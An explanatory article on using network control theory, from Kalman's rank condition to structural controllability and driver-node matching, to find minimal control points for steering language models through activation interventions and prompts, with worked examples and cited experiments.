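# Finding minimal control points for steering large neural networks

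## What it means to control a network through a few inputs

Network control is a branch of control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with outside signals. It deals with systems of many connected parts, such as power grids, nervous systems or the genes of a cell, where an engineer or experimenter can directly control only some parts and has to influence the rest through them. Researchers have recently tried the same mathematics on large neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots.

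Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons in each, or about 459,000 in all. Suppose someone wants to make the model less rude by changing the values of a handful of those neurons while it runs. Trying the neurons one at a time is feasible, but trying every pair would take about 105 billion experiments, and a pair may not be enough. A control point is a place where someone intervenes, whether a neuron, a larger component or a direction in the model's internal activity. The hope is that network control can find good control points by calculation.

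### Nodes, state and inputs

The theory represents a system as a network, in which nodes are the system's parts and edges are arrows showing which part acts directly on which. Each node has a number that changes over time, such as the traffic through a router or the activity of a neuron, and the list of all these numbers at one moment is the state. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) defines the state more strictly, as the least information about a system's past needed to predict how that past will affect the future. If the list leaves out something that influences the next step, calculations based on it describe a different system.

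The simplest rule for how a state changes is linear:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is the network's state at step t, a column of n numbers, one for each node. A is an n-by-n table of connection strengths. Its entry in row i and column j is how strongly node j acts on node i from one step to the next, and is zero if no arrow runs from j to i. The column u(t) holds the m signals that an outsider chooses freely at each step. B is an n-by-m table showing which nodes each signal enters and how strongly.

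A is usually already fixed by evolution, engineering or training, so the experimenter picks control points by choosing B. A column of B with one nonzero entry sends a signal into one node, while a column with many nonzero entries sends the same signal into many nodes in fixed proportions.

A network is controllable if suitable inputs can move it from any state to any other in finite time. *Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) compares this to driving a car, where a few inputs (the pedals and steering wheel) are enough to reach the desired speed and direction.

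### Kalman's rank condition

Whether a given B makes a network controllable is a matter of algebra. Start with every node at zero. After one step the state is Bu(0). After two steps it is ABu(0) + Bu(1), because the network has passed the first signal along its edges while the second was arriving. After three it is A²Bu(0) + ABu(1) + Bu(2). Every state within reach is therefore some mixture of the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on. Kalman's condition is that the network is controllable exactly when

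rank [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

where the rank is the number of independent directions among the columns. The list can stop at the power n−1. As Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, proves in a few lines, once a further step fails to add a new direction, no later step adds one either.

A small example that Żak borrows from an earlier work has two nodes and one arrow, which runs from node 2 to node 1 with strength a. There are two places to put a single signal:

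| Signal enters at | B | AB | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Node 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Node 2 | (0, 1) | (a, 0) | 2, if a is not zero |

An input at node 1 cannot control the network because no arrow runs from node 1 to node 2, so node 2 would stay at zero. A single input at node 2 can control both nodes by sending different signals at successive steps. Suppose the arrow from node 2 to node 1 has weight a = 0.5, and the target is 3 at node 1 and 4 at node 2. A signal of 6 at the first step sets node 2 to 6. At the second step, the arrow passes half of that, 3, to node 1, while a new signal of 4 sets node 2 to 4.

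A signal can reach every node in a network without fully controlling it, so even the best-connected node may not be a sufficient control point. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) gives an example in which a hub (node 1) receives the signal and has an arrow to each of two leaves (nodes 2 and 3). With strengths p and q on the two arrows, B is (1, 0, 0), AB is (0, p, q) and A²B is all zeros. The rank is 2, but full control requires 3. The signal reaches both leaves, but always in the ratio p to q, so no signal into the hub can raise one leaf and lower the other. Adding a second, independent signal into either leaf brings the rank up to 3.

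Kalman's 1963 paper shows that a rank below n equals the number of dimensions of the state that the inputs can affect. In the star with one signal, these dimensions form a plane inside a three-dimensional space.

(The vocabulary has a trap in it. Żak uses "controllable" for the ability to bring any state back to zero, and calls the ability to get from zero to any state "reachable". In step-by-step time the first is weaker. The two-node network with its signal at the wrong node passes, because with no input at all its activity dies out in two steps. Steering requires getting somewhere in particular, so "controllable" below always has the stronger sense, any state to any other.)

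The test is simple arithmetic for two or three nodes but hard to use on a large network. Liu and Barabási point out that it involves high powers of the connection strengths, which become so large or small that rounding errors can make the result wrong. The test also checks only one choice of B at a time. Liu and colleagues note that finding the smallest working set by brute force would require calculating a rank for each of the 2ᴺ − 1 combinations of N nodes. That is seven combinations for three nodes, but a number about 138,000 digits long for the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B.

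Most of the field's history consists of ways around such obstacles. *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (Kalman, 1960) traces the idea of controllability to a discussion in 1954, when someone observed that a controller could bring the error of an ordinary machine to exactly zero in finite time, though nobody could yet prove it. Kalman's work with states from 1957 on supplied the proof, and controllability became a concept in its own right. Engineers seldom know the entries of A exactly, so in 1974 C.-T. Lin showed how to judge controllability from the pattern of connections alone, for nearly all values of their strengths. *A Simplification of a Step in Lin's Proof of the Structural Controllability* (Ma, Olshevsky and Wang, 2018) restates this result for beginners. In 2011 Liu, Slotine and Barabási replaced the brute-force search with maximum matching, a fast calculation on the wiring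 diagram, and tried it on real networks, including a worm's nervous system. Neuroscientists then applied the methods to maps of the human brain. Language models came last, and the survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) finds that control theory and language model research have been converging faster since 2023.

One of the old obstacles, not knowing the connection strengths, is absent for anyone who has a language model's weights. It is much less obvious what should count as the state and what should count as time.

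### A transformer as a controlled system

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each. This vector, called the residual stream, passes through the layers, and each layer adds to it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, describe each layer's work as two additions. First, attention heads add information drawn from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it. Then feed-forward neurons add to the result. In the simplest version, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function to get a single value (its activation), and adds that value times a fixed output vector back into the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the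 final token's vector into a prediction of the next token.

Steering means changing these internal values while the model runs, without changing its weights. The most common way is to add a vector. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, h' = h + αv, where h is the vector before the intervention, v is the direction of the change and α is its strength. The direction v is the difference between the model's internal vectors recorded under two contrasting conditions, scaled to length one.

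The other common way is to set a neuron's value by hand, which involves nearly the same arithmetic as adding a steering vector. If a neuron would have had activation 2, holding it at 5 adds an extra 3 times its output vector to the stream. So a neuron also provides a direction to push along, one fixed by training. In the linear model, a steering vector and a neuron's output vector can each be a column of B. Attention heads fit this model less well, because the direction of a head's output can change from one token to the next.

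A language model produces one token after another, so token order is an obvious measure of time, but the control calculations mostly use depth instead. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) treat layer 1 as the first step and layer 2 as the second, and the run ends when the vector leaves the top layer. Their state is the last token's vector. Kalman's rule requires a state to contain everything that affects the next step, and attention also reads the earlier tokens, so they freeze those tokens' vectors at the values they have for a given prompt. This is harmless during a single pass through the layers because earlier tokens in these models never receive anything from later ones.

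A layer is not linear, so the next move is to linearise it. Run the model on a prompt, note the vector at each layer, and calculate how a small change in each number going into a layer alters each number coming out. The resulting table plays the part of A for that layer. Nettasinghe and Joseph's version of the linear model then reads

δx(ℓ+1) ≈ A(ℓ)δx(ℓ) + A(ℓ)v(ℓ)u(ℓ)

where δx(ℓ) is the departure from the ordinary run at layer ℓ, v(ℓ) is the steering direction and u(ℓ) the size of the push. The second term contains A(ℓ) because they add the push just before the layer, which then transforms it along with everything else.

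This differs from the textbook case in three ways. First, the matrix A changes with the layer and the prompt, so the rank condition uses products of different matrices instead of powers of one matrix. Second, the approximation is only good for small changes, and how small must be measured. Third, the number of layers limits the number of steps. GPT-2-large, the biggest model in Nettasinghe and Joseph's experiments, has 36 layers and a residual stream of 1,280 numbers. One steering direction per layer gives at most 36 columns. The inputs can therefore reach at most 36 of the 1,280 dimensions, whichever directions one picks, which rules out complete control in Kalman's sense.

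At the other extreme, Skifstad and colleagues allow an arbitrary vector at every layer, which makes B the identity matrix. The rank condition then holds trivially after a single step because the inputs act directly on every coordinate of the state. Neither arrangement answers the question about the handful of neurons, because the first cannot reach every state and the second no longer uses a small set of inputs.

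### Three meanings of "minimal"

The "smallest" set of control points might mean the one with the fewest components, the one that needs the least control energy, or the one with the fewest side effects. A set that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

Even counting components is ambiguous. The graph methods count driver nodes, each of which needs its own independent signal, but one signal can feed many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) gives the extreme case. If every node in a network also acts on itself, a single signal can be enough by the count of Liu and colleagues, but it has to be wired to all n nodes. Similarly, adding one steering vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B is one signal, but it generally changes all 4,096 numbers in the stream. Control through "a single direction" therefore means one signal that may reach many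 components, while control through a single neuron means that only one component is touched.

Control energy is the sum of the squared inputs that a change requires. The rank condition does not measure it. In the two-node example, weakening the arrow from 0.5 to 0.001 leaves the rank at 2, so the network is still controllable. But putting node 1 at 3 now takes a first signal of 3,000 instead of 6, which raises that signal's energy from 36 to 9 million. For whole networks, these energies can be calculated from a matrix called the Gramian. Using fewer control points also tends to require more energy. Suppose that a unit push at one layer of a model shifts the output by 3, that a unit push at another shifts it by 4, and that the target is a shift of 10. Using the stronger layer alone takes a push of 2.5, at an energy of 6.25. Using both layers, with pushes of 1.2 and 1.6, produces the same shift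 at an energy of 4. This tradeoff can be strong in large networks. Yan, Tsekenis and colleagues (2015), in *Spectrum of controlling and observing complex networks*, found that the spread in energy between easy and hard directions of the state depends strongly on the number of driver nodes.

Steering a model can have side effects that its users would notice. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* warns that too strong a push can make the model less fluent, and Skifstad and colleagues cite evidence that large perturbations degrade performance. Low energy therefore probably helps, but it doesn't guarantee that there are no side effects, because energy measures only the size of a push and not its effect on other features. Skifstad and colleagues prove that the smallest change that gives a feature a chosen strength is a push straight along that feature's direction.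 Other features stay nearly the same only if their directions are close to perpendicular to it, which is an assumption about the model. For example, if the directions for rudeness and informality have an overlap (a cosine) of 0.3, a push of 10 units against rudeness also reduces informality by 3 units, and the energy calculation doesn't show this.

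## Deciding what has to be controlled

How many inputs a network needs and where they can go depend on the goal. Kalman's condition tests for the most demanding goal, full-state control, which means controlling every node at once. Montanari, Duan and Motter (2023) point out in *Target Controllability and Target Observability of Structured Network Systems* that full-state control of a large network is often infeasible or unnecessary.

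The alternative is to name the quantities that matter. Let y = Cx, where each of the r rows of C defines one quantity as a weighted sum of the nodes' values. Output control means that, from any starting state, some input brings y to any chosen value in finite time. The reachable outputs are mixtures of the columns in Kalman's condition, each multiplied by C. If the rows of C are independent, the condition is

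rank [CB, CAB, CA²B, …, CAⁿ⁻¹B] = r

Target control is the special case in which each row of C selects a single node (*Sufficient Control of Complex Networks*, 2023). If C selects every node, the condition reduces to Kalman's.

The star network from the previous section, with one signal entering the hub and arrows of strength p and q to two leaves, shows how much the goal matters:

| Goal | CB | CAB | Rank | Rank needed |
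| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three nodes | (1, 0, 0) | (0, p, q) | 2 | 3 |
| Both leaves | (0, 0) | (p, q) | 1 | 2 |
| The hub and one leaf | (1, 0) | (0, p) | 2 | 2 |
| The difference between the leaves | 0 | p − q | 1, if p and q differ | 1 |

So the signal can set the difference between the leaves to any value, even though it can't set the leaves separately. With p = 2 and q = 1, a signal of 5 puts the leaves at 10 and 5, a difference of 5. Both leaves have risen, but the goal only covered their difference. Output control doesn't constrain anything outside y, which makes it easier than full-state control but also allows side effects.

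A smaller goal also widens the choice of control points. Take a chain of four nodes, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4. Controlling all of it with one signal requires an input at node 1. If only nodes 3 and 4 matter, an input at node 1, 2 or 3 will do, as *The Controllability of Caenorhabditis elegans Neural Network from Larva to Adult* notes in a study of a small worm. If only node 4 matters, any of the four will do. (Biologists have used target control on the worm's muscles, and on regions of the human brain.)

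### One score can be moved from almost anywhere

Suppose we want Llama 3.1 8B to answer English questions in French. Full-state control would mean setting all 4,096 numbers in the last token's vector, and it isn't clear which values to choose, since a French answer about tides has a different vector from one about taxes.

In output control, only one number has to be controlled. A crude choice is the model's score for "Le" as its first word minus its score for "The". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model computes the score of each possible next token by multiplying the final vector by a row of weights for that token. The difference is therefore y = cx, where c is the row for "Le" minus the row for "The", so the matrix C has one row instead of 4,096.

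Now push by an amount u along a direction v just before layer ℓ. In the linearised model with L layers, the score changes by about gu, where

g = c A(L) ⋯ A(ℓ+1) A(ℓ) v

This number g is the gain. With one input and one output, the matrix in the rank condition is g itself, so its rank is 1 whenever g is not zero. The score is then locally controllable from that component, meaning that small changes in u can move the score to any value in some interval around its current one.

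Almost every component passes this test. The gain is zero only if v is exactly perpendicular to the row c A(L) ⋯ A(ℓ), and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has zero probability of being so. A neuron fails only if it is perpendicular by coincidence or if nothing connects it to the score. The yes-or-no test was enough to distinguish the two nodes in the earlier example, but it isn't enough to choose among 459,000 neurons. Even a neuron with a tiny gain passes, although, like the weakened arrow in that example, it needs an enormous push, probably far outside the range where the linear approximation is accurate.

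To decide what has to be controlled, it helps to ask how strongly a component must be pushed, on which prompts that strength works, and what else it changes. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows how much the required strength can vary between layers. For each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav found the direction that best separates English from Chinese text, then pushed along it while the model responded to English sentences. A strength of 1 is the average distance between the two languages along that layer's direction. At layer 17, a strength of 3 made 95% of the output's characters Chinese. At layer 24, a strength of 0.5 was enough for 98%, while at layer 12 a strength of 3 left a sample answer in English.

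Srivastav also tried random directions. At layer 18, with a strength of 5, steering along the language direction produced 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. The random directions almost certainly have nonzero gain, so they would pass the controllability test too.

Srivastav puts the safe range for pushes at layers 17 to 23. Layer 24 looks like the best control point when judged by dose alone, but Srivastav found that pushes there easily send the model into repetitive loops. The effective layers for Spanish were 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, and French would need its own search.

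### Making the target measurable

"Answer in French" becomes a control target once someone has fixed a score, a threshold, a distribution of prompts and a limit on lost quality. Write s(x, u) for the score when intervention u is applied to prompt x. The requirement is then

P[s(x, u) ≥ τ] ≥ 1 − ε, with an average loss of quality of at most κ

where the probability runs over prompts drawn from the chosen distribution. For example, on 95% of a fixed collection of English questions, a language classifier must label at least 90% of the answer as French, and the share of correct answers may fall by no more than 2 percentage points.

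Counting characters works as a score for Chinese but not for French or Spanish, which share an alphabet with English, so for Spanish Srivastav used the probability given by a language classifier. The preference for "Le" over "The" has a gradient, which the control calculations need, but a model can open with "Le" and continue in English. It therefore makes sense to search with a smooth score and test with a stricter one. Subtler behaviours need a judge, and judges make mistakes. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, steered models towards occupational roles such as lawyer or cashier and had a language model grade the answers. A human who compared 50 pairs of answers had a preference in 49 and agreed with the model's grading in 38.

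The same experiments show why the definition should include the prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that adding a role's vector raised the success rate by 36.7 percentage points on questions from the role's own field and by 20.0 points on other questions. *LangFIR* (2026), whose twelve target languages include French, uses separate data for building, tuning and testing the steering vector. Its prompts ask for a translation without naming the language, so a switch to the target language can't be due to the prompt.

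Success also varies with the target. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for making a model respond in a chosen language, one family of steering methods scored 95.7% for English and 9.0% for Greek.

Quality is the requirement that papers most often include in the success score. *LangFIR* multiplies the success rate by BLEU, a measure of translation quality, calculated only on the successful answers. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) takes the harmonic mean of language success and relevance, so perfect French with a relevance of 0.2 scores 0.33 instead of the 0.6 an ordinary average would give. Both are better than counting French words, but a gain on one measure can still offset a loss on the other. Under the product, 60% success at a BLEU of 32 scores slightly higher than 95% success at a BLEU of 20. With a separate limit on quality loss, a higher success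 rate can't make up for too large a drop in quality.

The loss from steering may also appear at a later step than the gain. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steered models chose correctly between using a tool, asking for missing information and declining. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method beat ordinary prompting on that decision, with 42.0% against 40.5%, but did worse on the follow-up, with 16.25% against 24.5%. Srivastav's samples contain a smaller case. Srivastav judges that steering into Spanish preserves meaning, but one steered reply to a statement about diabetes research would get full marks from a language classifier even though the model wrote that it hoped the information was useful and asked what the query was about.

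### Which outputs can a model reach?

The available inputs may be unable to reach even a well-defined target. Researchers first studied this problem for prompts, where the input is text rather than a change to the activations.

In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) called a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some input makes the model produce it almost surely. They counted a sentence as meaningful, roughly, if one could assemble it from pieces of text on the Internet. They proved that controlling the last few tokens of a conversation requires the model's map from the earlier context to its next output to cover every possible output, and that it is sufficient if a single position in the context can produce every output, one-to-one. Their conclusion that chatbots are controllable assumes that well-trained models map meanings to meanings in effectively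 this way. They did not test controllability experimentally, so whether real models satisfy the conditions remained open.

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia text and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. When the target was the passage's true next token, the search succeeded over 97% of the time on Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. In a smaller test, where the targets were the 75 tokens the model already ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b, though prompts of four tokens or fewer could sometimes turn one of the least likely continuations into the most likely.

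These are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Bhargava and colleagues also proved that a single self-attention layer can't produce a given output if the existing text pushes the layer's output too far from it. The shift that k added tokens can overcome grows at most in proportion to k. This proof doesn't extend to a whole model. The experiments controlled only one output token, and an answer in French can have hundreds.

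*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) replaced the search with sampling, which works for longer outputs and gives a statistical guarantee. It treats a conversation as the system, the user's messages as the inputs and some measurement of the reply, such as its formality from 0 to 1, as the output. The reachable set of a starting conversation contains the output values that some input can produce. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every start or, in the version the paper estimates, from at least a share 1 − α of starts.

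To estimate a reachable set, divide the measurement into N bins and draw m random inputs. If a bin has probability p or more, all m samples miss it with probability at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any such bin is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, and keeping that below δ requires

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

For formality in ten bins, with p and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the model works, and when Cheng and colleagues checked it on a real model, about 40 samples were enough. Their worked example for toxicity gives 2,204 samples instead of the 5,073 that the formula gives, apparently because they mixed logarithms of different bases. For the controllable set, they repeat the procedure from k random starts and keep only the values that appear every time. With α = 0.1 and the two error settings in their bound at 0.05, k is 57.

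Controllability varied by model, task and prompt. None of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters was fully controllable when asked for stories of a given formality and corrected over five turns. With five examples in the first message, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B was not. When the models were asked for sentences with a given average word length, the controllable share of the range was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. Controllability rose with size among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so larger models may well do better. But without examples, the 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

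Here, a value is "uncontrollable" if the chosen distribution of inputs rarely produces it. Other inputs still might, and Cheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that some prompt does reach the extremes of formality. They stress that the guarantee doesn't carry over to other inputs, measurements or starting conversations. A controllable model may still not produce the value requested. Two image generators covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1.

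The framework allows activation pushes as inputs, although the experiments used only prompts. For a yes-or-no target such as French, N is 2, and 72 random doses at one neuron would be enough to test a single prompt at the same settings. However, the definition lets the input differ from one start to the next. Suppose one prompt needs a dose of 2 to produce French and turns to gibberish at 5, while another needs at least 5. French is reachable from both, but no fixed dose works for both. A vector left on has to work for every start at the same dose, unless something measures the output and adjusts the dose. The method also treats the model as a black box, so it can rule out a proposed neuron but can't suggest which of the 459,000 to try.

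## Counting the necessary inputs from the wiring

Structural control theory can suggest control points using only a list of which nodes act on which. It treats every nonzero entry of A and B as a number that can take any value. A network is structurally controllable if some choice of these numbers satisfies Kalman's rank condition. Liu and Barabási explain that one working choice is enough because if any choice works, almost every choice does.

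The exceptions depend on exact coincidences among the arrow strengths. One occurs in the star network from before, with one signal into the hub, if arrows also run in both directions between the two leaves and all four arrows have strength 1. When this network starts at zero, the leaves always have equal values, so no signal can make them differ. Changing the strength of one of the hub's arrows to 1.1 makes the network controllable.

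### Lin's two conditions

Lin's 1974 theorem states that a network with given inputs is structurally controllable unless it contains an inaccessible node or a dilation. A node is inaccessible if no path of arrows leads to it from any input. A dilation is a set of nodes with more members than the total number of nodes and inputs that point into it.

The plain star has a dilation because only the hub sends to the two leaves. The extra arrows between the leaves remove it, since the leaves then have three senders (the hub and the leaves themselves). A second outside signal into one leaf also removes it. Neither check requires arithmetic with connection strengths, so both avoid the rounding errors of Kalman's test.

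### Finding the smallest number of signals

Lin's conditions test a given set of inputs. To find the smallest set, Liu and colleagues used a matching, which is a set of arrows of which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A maximum matching, M*, has as many arrows as possible. Their minimum input theorem gives the number of driver nodes as

N_D = max(1, N − |M*|)

where N is the number of nodes and |M*| the number of arrows in the matching. A node at the end of a matching arrow gets its signal from inside the network. Every other node is a driver node and needs its own signal from outside. A chain therefore needs one signal, at its start. A star with a hub and 100 leaves needs 100, because only one of the hub's arrows can belong to the matching. In a ring, every node is at the end of a matching arrow, and one signal at any node is enough.

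An example from Liu and Barabási has five nodes and the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 1→4, 4→3 and 5→5. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Write each node twice, once in a column of senders and once in a column of receivers, and draw every arrow from the left column to the right.
2. Pair each sender with a free receiver. Suppose we pair 1 with 3. Then 4 has no partner, because its only arrow goes to 3. Node 5 pairs with itself. That makes two arrows.
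3. Look for a swap that makes room for another pair. Moving 1 from receiver 3 to receiver 4 frees receiver 3 for sender 4. The matching is now 1→4, 4→3 and 5→5.
4. Stop when no swap adds an arrow. Nodes 2 and 3 have no outgoing arrows, so three is the maximum.
5. Read off the receivers without a partner, which are nodes 1 and 2. These are the driver nodes, and N_D = 5 − 3 = 2.

Node 5 is still inaccessible because it pairs with itself and no arrow leads to it from the rest of the network. Wiring the second signal to node 5 as well as node 2 fixes this without adding a signal.

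The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm organises these swaps so that the search takes at most about √N × L steps, where L is the number of arrows. For 10,000 nodes and 100,000 arrows, that is roughly 10 million steps, which a laptop can do quickly. *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016) ran the algorithm with NetworkX, a free Python package.

### What the count gives for real networks

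Liu and colleagues applied the theorem to 37 real networks, from food webs to the Internet. The fraction of nodes that had to be drivers ranged from about 1% to over 96%. The table shows six of these networks. Its last column comes from a different model, explained below, in *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks*.

| Network | Nodes | Driver nodes | Driver nodes after shuffling the arrows | Driver nodes if the state is on the arrows |
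| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 3.4% |
| Web pages at nd.edu | 325,729 | 67.7% | 62.2% | 27.1% |
| Metabolism of *E. coli* | 2,275 | 38.2% | 21.8% | 18.2% |
| Electronic circuit | 512 | 23.2% | 19.4% | 45.9% |
| Trust between Slashdot users | 82,168 | 4.5% | 27.8% | 32.3% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 59.7% |

Most nodes in gene regulatory networks need a separate signal. This was a surprise, because networks that exist to control a cell might be expected to need few drivers. They probably need so many because they resemble stars, in which a few regulators each act on many genes. In the firm, by contrast, a single signal is enough for all 77 people.

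In the shuffled networks, each node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing arrows, but the arrows connect nodes at random. Shuffling usually changed the count little, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the count depends mainly on how many arrows each node has. But they judged the agreement between original and shuffled counts across networks whose counts differ by up to six orders of magnitude, a range that makes moderate errors look small. For Slashdot, for example, shuffling raised the count sixfold.

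Dense networks need few drivers. In a large random network whose nodes have k arrows on average, incoming and outgoing combined, the fraction of drivers falls roughly as e^(−k/2), which is about 0.7% at k = 10. Networks whose nodes have very unequal numbers of arrows need more drivers.

Drivers also tend not to be hubs. Liu and colleagues split the nodes of two kinds of model network into thirds by number of arrows and found significantly more drivers in the lowest third than in the highest. In the real networks, the average driver had either significantly fewer arrows than the average node or about as many. This follows from the matching, because a node with many incoming arrows usually has one that is free, while a node with many outgoing arrows can still use only one of them. So the method tends to pick poorly connected nodes because the rest of the network can't control them separately,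 not because they have a large influence.

### The count depends on the model

The last column of the table shows how much the count depends on what the nodes and arrows stand for. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* puts the state on the arrows. Each node turns the values on its incoming arrows into values on its outgoing ones, and a driver node can set each of its outgoing arrows separately. The drivers are then mostly the nodes with more outgoing than incoming arrows, so hubs become good places to intervene. With the same wiring diagrams, the share of nodes that must be drivers drops from 96.5% to 3.4% for yeast and rises from 1.3% to 59.7% for the firm.

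*Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* (Cowan, Chastain and colleagues, 2011) raised a more damaging objection. Liu and colleagues worked in continuous time, where a node without an arrow to itself keeps its value unless something else changes it. Real nodes seldom do this, since proteins break down and a neuron without input returns to its resting level. Adding a decay rate to each node is mathematically the same as adding an arrow from the node to itself. Every node can then pair with itself, so the self-loops form a maximum matching and N_D is 1 for every network.

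The proof starts with a network in which one signal enters every node, all arrows between different nodes have strength zero, and every node has a different decay rate. This network is controllable, so by Lin's result it remains controllable for almost every other choice of strengths. The signal doesn't have to enter every node, as long as every other node is downstream of one it enters.

A two-node example shows how one signal can set two values. Suppose both nodes start at 0 and receive the same signal, but node 1 keeps 50% of its value at each step and node 2 keeps 90%. After signals of 2.5 and then 1.75, node 1 is at 0.5 × 2.5 + 1.75 = 3 and node 2 is at 0.9 × 2.5 + 1.75 = 4. This works because the nodes keep different fractions of their values. If node 2 keeps 51% instead of 90%, the same target requires signals of 100 and then −47. If both keep 50%, their values are always equal, so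 no signal can reach the target.

Cowan and colleagues call their own conclusion, that one input controls any network, "neither reasonable nor practical". They argue that it is more important to know whether a system is almost uncontrollable, like the pair at 50% and 51%. They also point out that reaching a state is different from staying there. To hold several quantities at chosen values, a controller needs at least as many independent inputs as quantities. Keeping a model's rudeness low and its formality high throughout an answer would therefore take at least two inputs, even if one could bring both to the right values for a moment.

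Liu and Barabási answer that the objection depends on the decay rates being free numbers. If every node has the same self-loop, the count is the same as with no self-loops, because adding a multiple w of the identity matrix to A only mixes the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on with one another, which leaves the rank unchanged. When the strengths are known, they calculate the count, N_D, as the largest number of independent eigenvectors of A that share one eigenvalue.

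Both sides are right about the mathematics. They disagree about whether the decay rates of real nodes differ enough to exploit, and a wiring diagram doesn't contain that information.

### Several driver sets, and signals that enter several nodes

Even when the model is settled, the count may not determine which nodes are the drivers. The five-node example has a second maximum matching, 1→2, 4→3 and 5→5, which makes nodes 1 and 4 the drivers instead of 1 and 2. *Control hubs of complex networks and a polynomial-time identification algorithm* (2022) notes that most networks have more than one maximum matching. If a program returns only one driver set, that set is often an arbitrary choice among several.

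Some nodes, such as those without incoming arrows, are in every minimum set. Others are in only some sets or in none. *Altering nodes types in controlling complex networks* (2019) describes dense networks at two extremes, some where most nodes can be drivers and others where most are never needed. Liu and Barabási report that the share of nodes belonging to at least one minimum set can exceed 90%, in which case being a possible driver hardly distinguishes a node.

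The five-node network also needs more points of entry than signals: its two signals have to enter nodes 1, 2 and 5 (or 1, 4 and 5). Someone who wants to change as few neurons as possible cares about points of entry. How hard they are to minimise depends on whether the connection strengths are free or given:

| Quantity to minimise | Connection strengths | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent signals | Free | Fast, by maximum matching |
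| Independent signals | Given | Fast, from the eigenvalues |
| Nodes that signals enter | Free | Fast, by graph methods |
| Nodes that signals enter | Given | NP-hard |

NP-hard means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the network's size, unless P = NP. The proof is in Olshevsky (2013), *Minimal Controllability Problems*. If A has n different eigenvalues, there are n weighted sums of node values that, without input, would each grow or shrink by their own factor at every step. An input has to affect all of these sums, so it must enter at least one node from each. Choosing the fewest nodes that do this is the hitting set problem, already known to be NP-hard. Olshevsky shows that any hitting set problem can be turned into a network. For example, the smallest group of numbers that includes at least one member of each of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1,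 3} and {1, 2, 3} has two numbers. The corresponding network has eight nodes, and a signal has to enter three of them.

For some constant c, even finding a set of nodes within a factor of c log n of the smallest is NP-hard. A greedy method that repeatedly adds the node that raises the rank most is guaranteed to come within a factor of some constant times log n. In Olshevsky's experiments on random networks, it always found a set of one or two nodes.

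For free strengths, *Minimal Driver Nodes for Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Dynamical Systems* (Doostmohammadian, 2019) gives an exact method that takes on the order of n^2.5 steps. It can return more nodes than Liu and colleagues' count because each signal enters only one node. The problem is harder with known strengths because exact coincidences among them can make the structural answer wrong. A trained network's weights are known, but training is unlikely to produce many such coincidences. The fast structural method should usually give the right answer, except where the network's designers have fixed some weights to be equal.

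### Driver nodes in layered networks

A neural network without loops is an easy case for matching. Suppose that every unit in one layer has an arrow to every unit in the next, and that the layers have w₁, w₂, …, w_L units. The largest matching between two neighbouring layers has as many arrows as the narrower one has units. Subtracting these from the total number of units gives

N_D = w₁ + the sum of all increases in width from one layer to the next

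A network with widths 4, 3, 3 and 2 has 12 units, and its largest matching has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 arrows, so it needs four driver nodes. These are the four input units, because no arrows point into them and every other unit can be matched. A network with widths 2, 4 and 2 also needs four driver nodes, because it has eight units and its largest matching has 2 + 2 = 4 arrows. The drivers are the two input units and any two of the four hidden units. There are six ways to choose the hidden pair, all equally valid under the theory.

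The formula uses only the layer widths, so the 2-4-2 network has the same four drivers whether it is trained to recognise spam, trained to predict rainfall, or left with random weights. The method ignores the weights, which determine how much each hidden unit matters for recognising spam.

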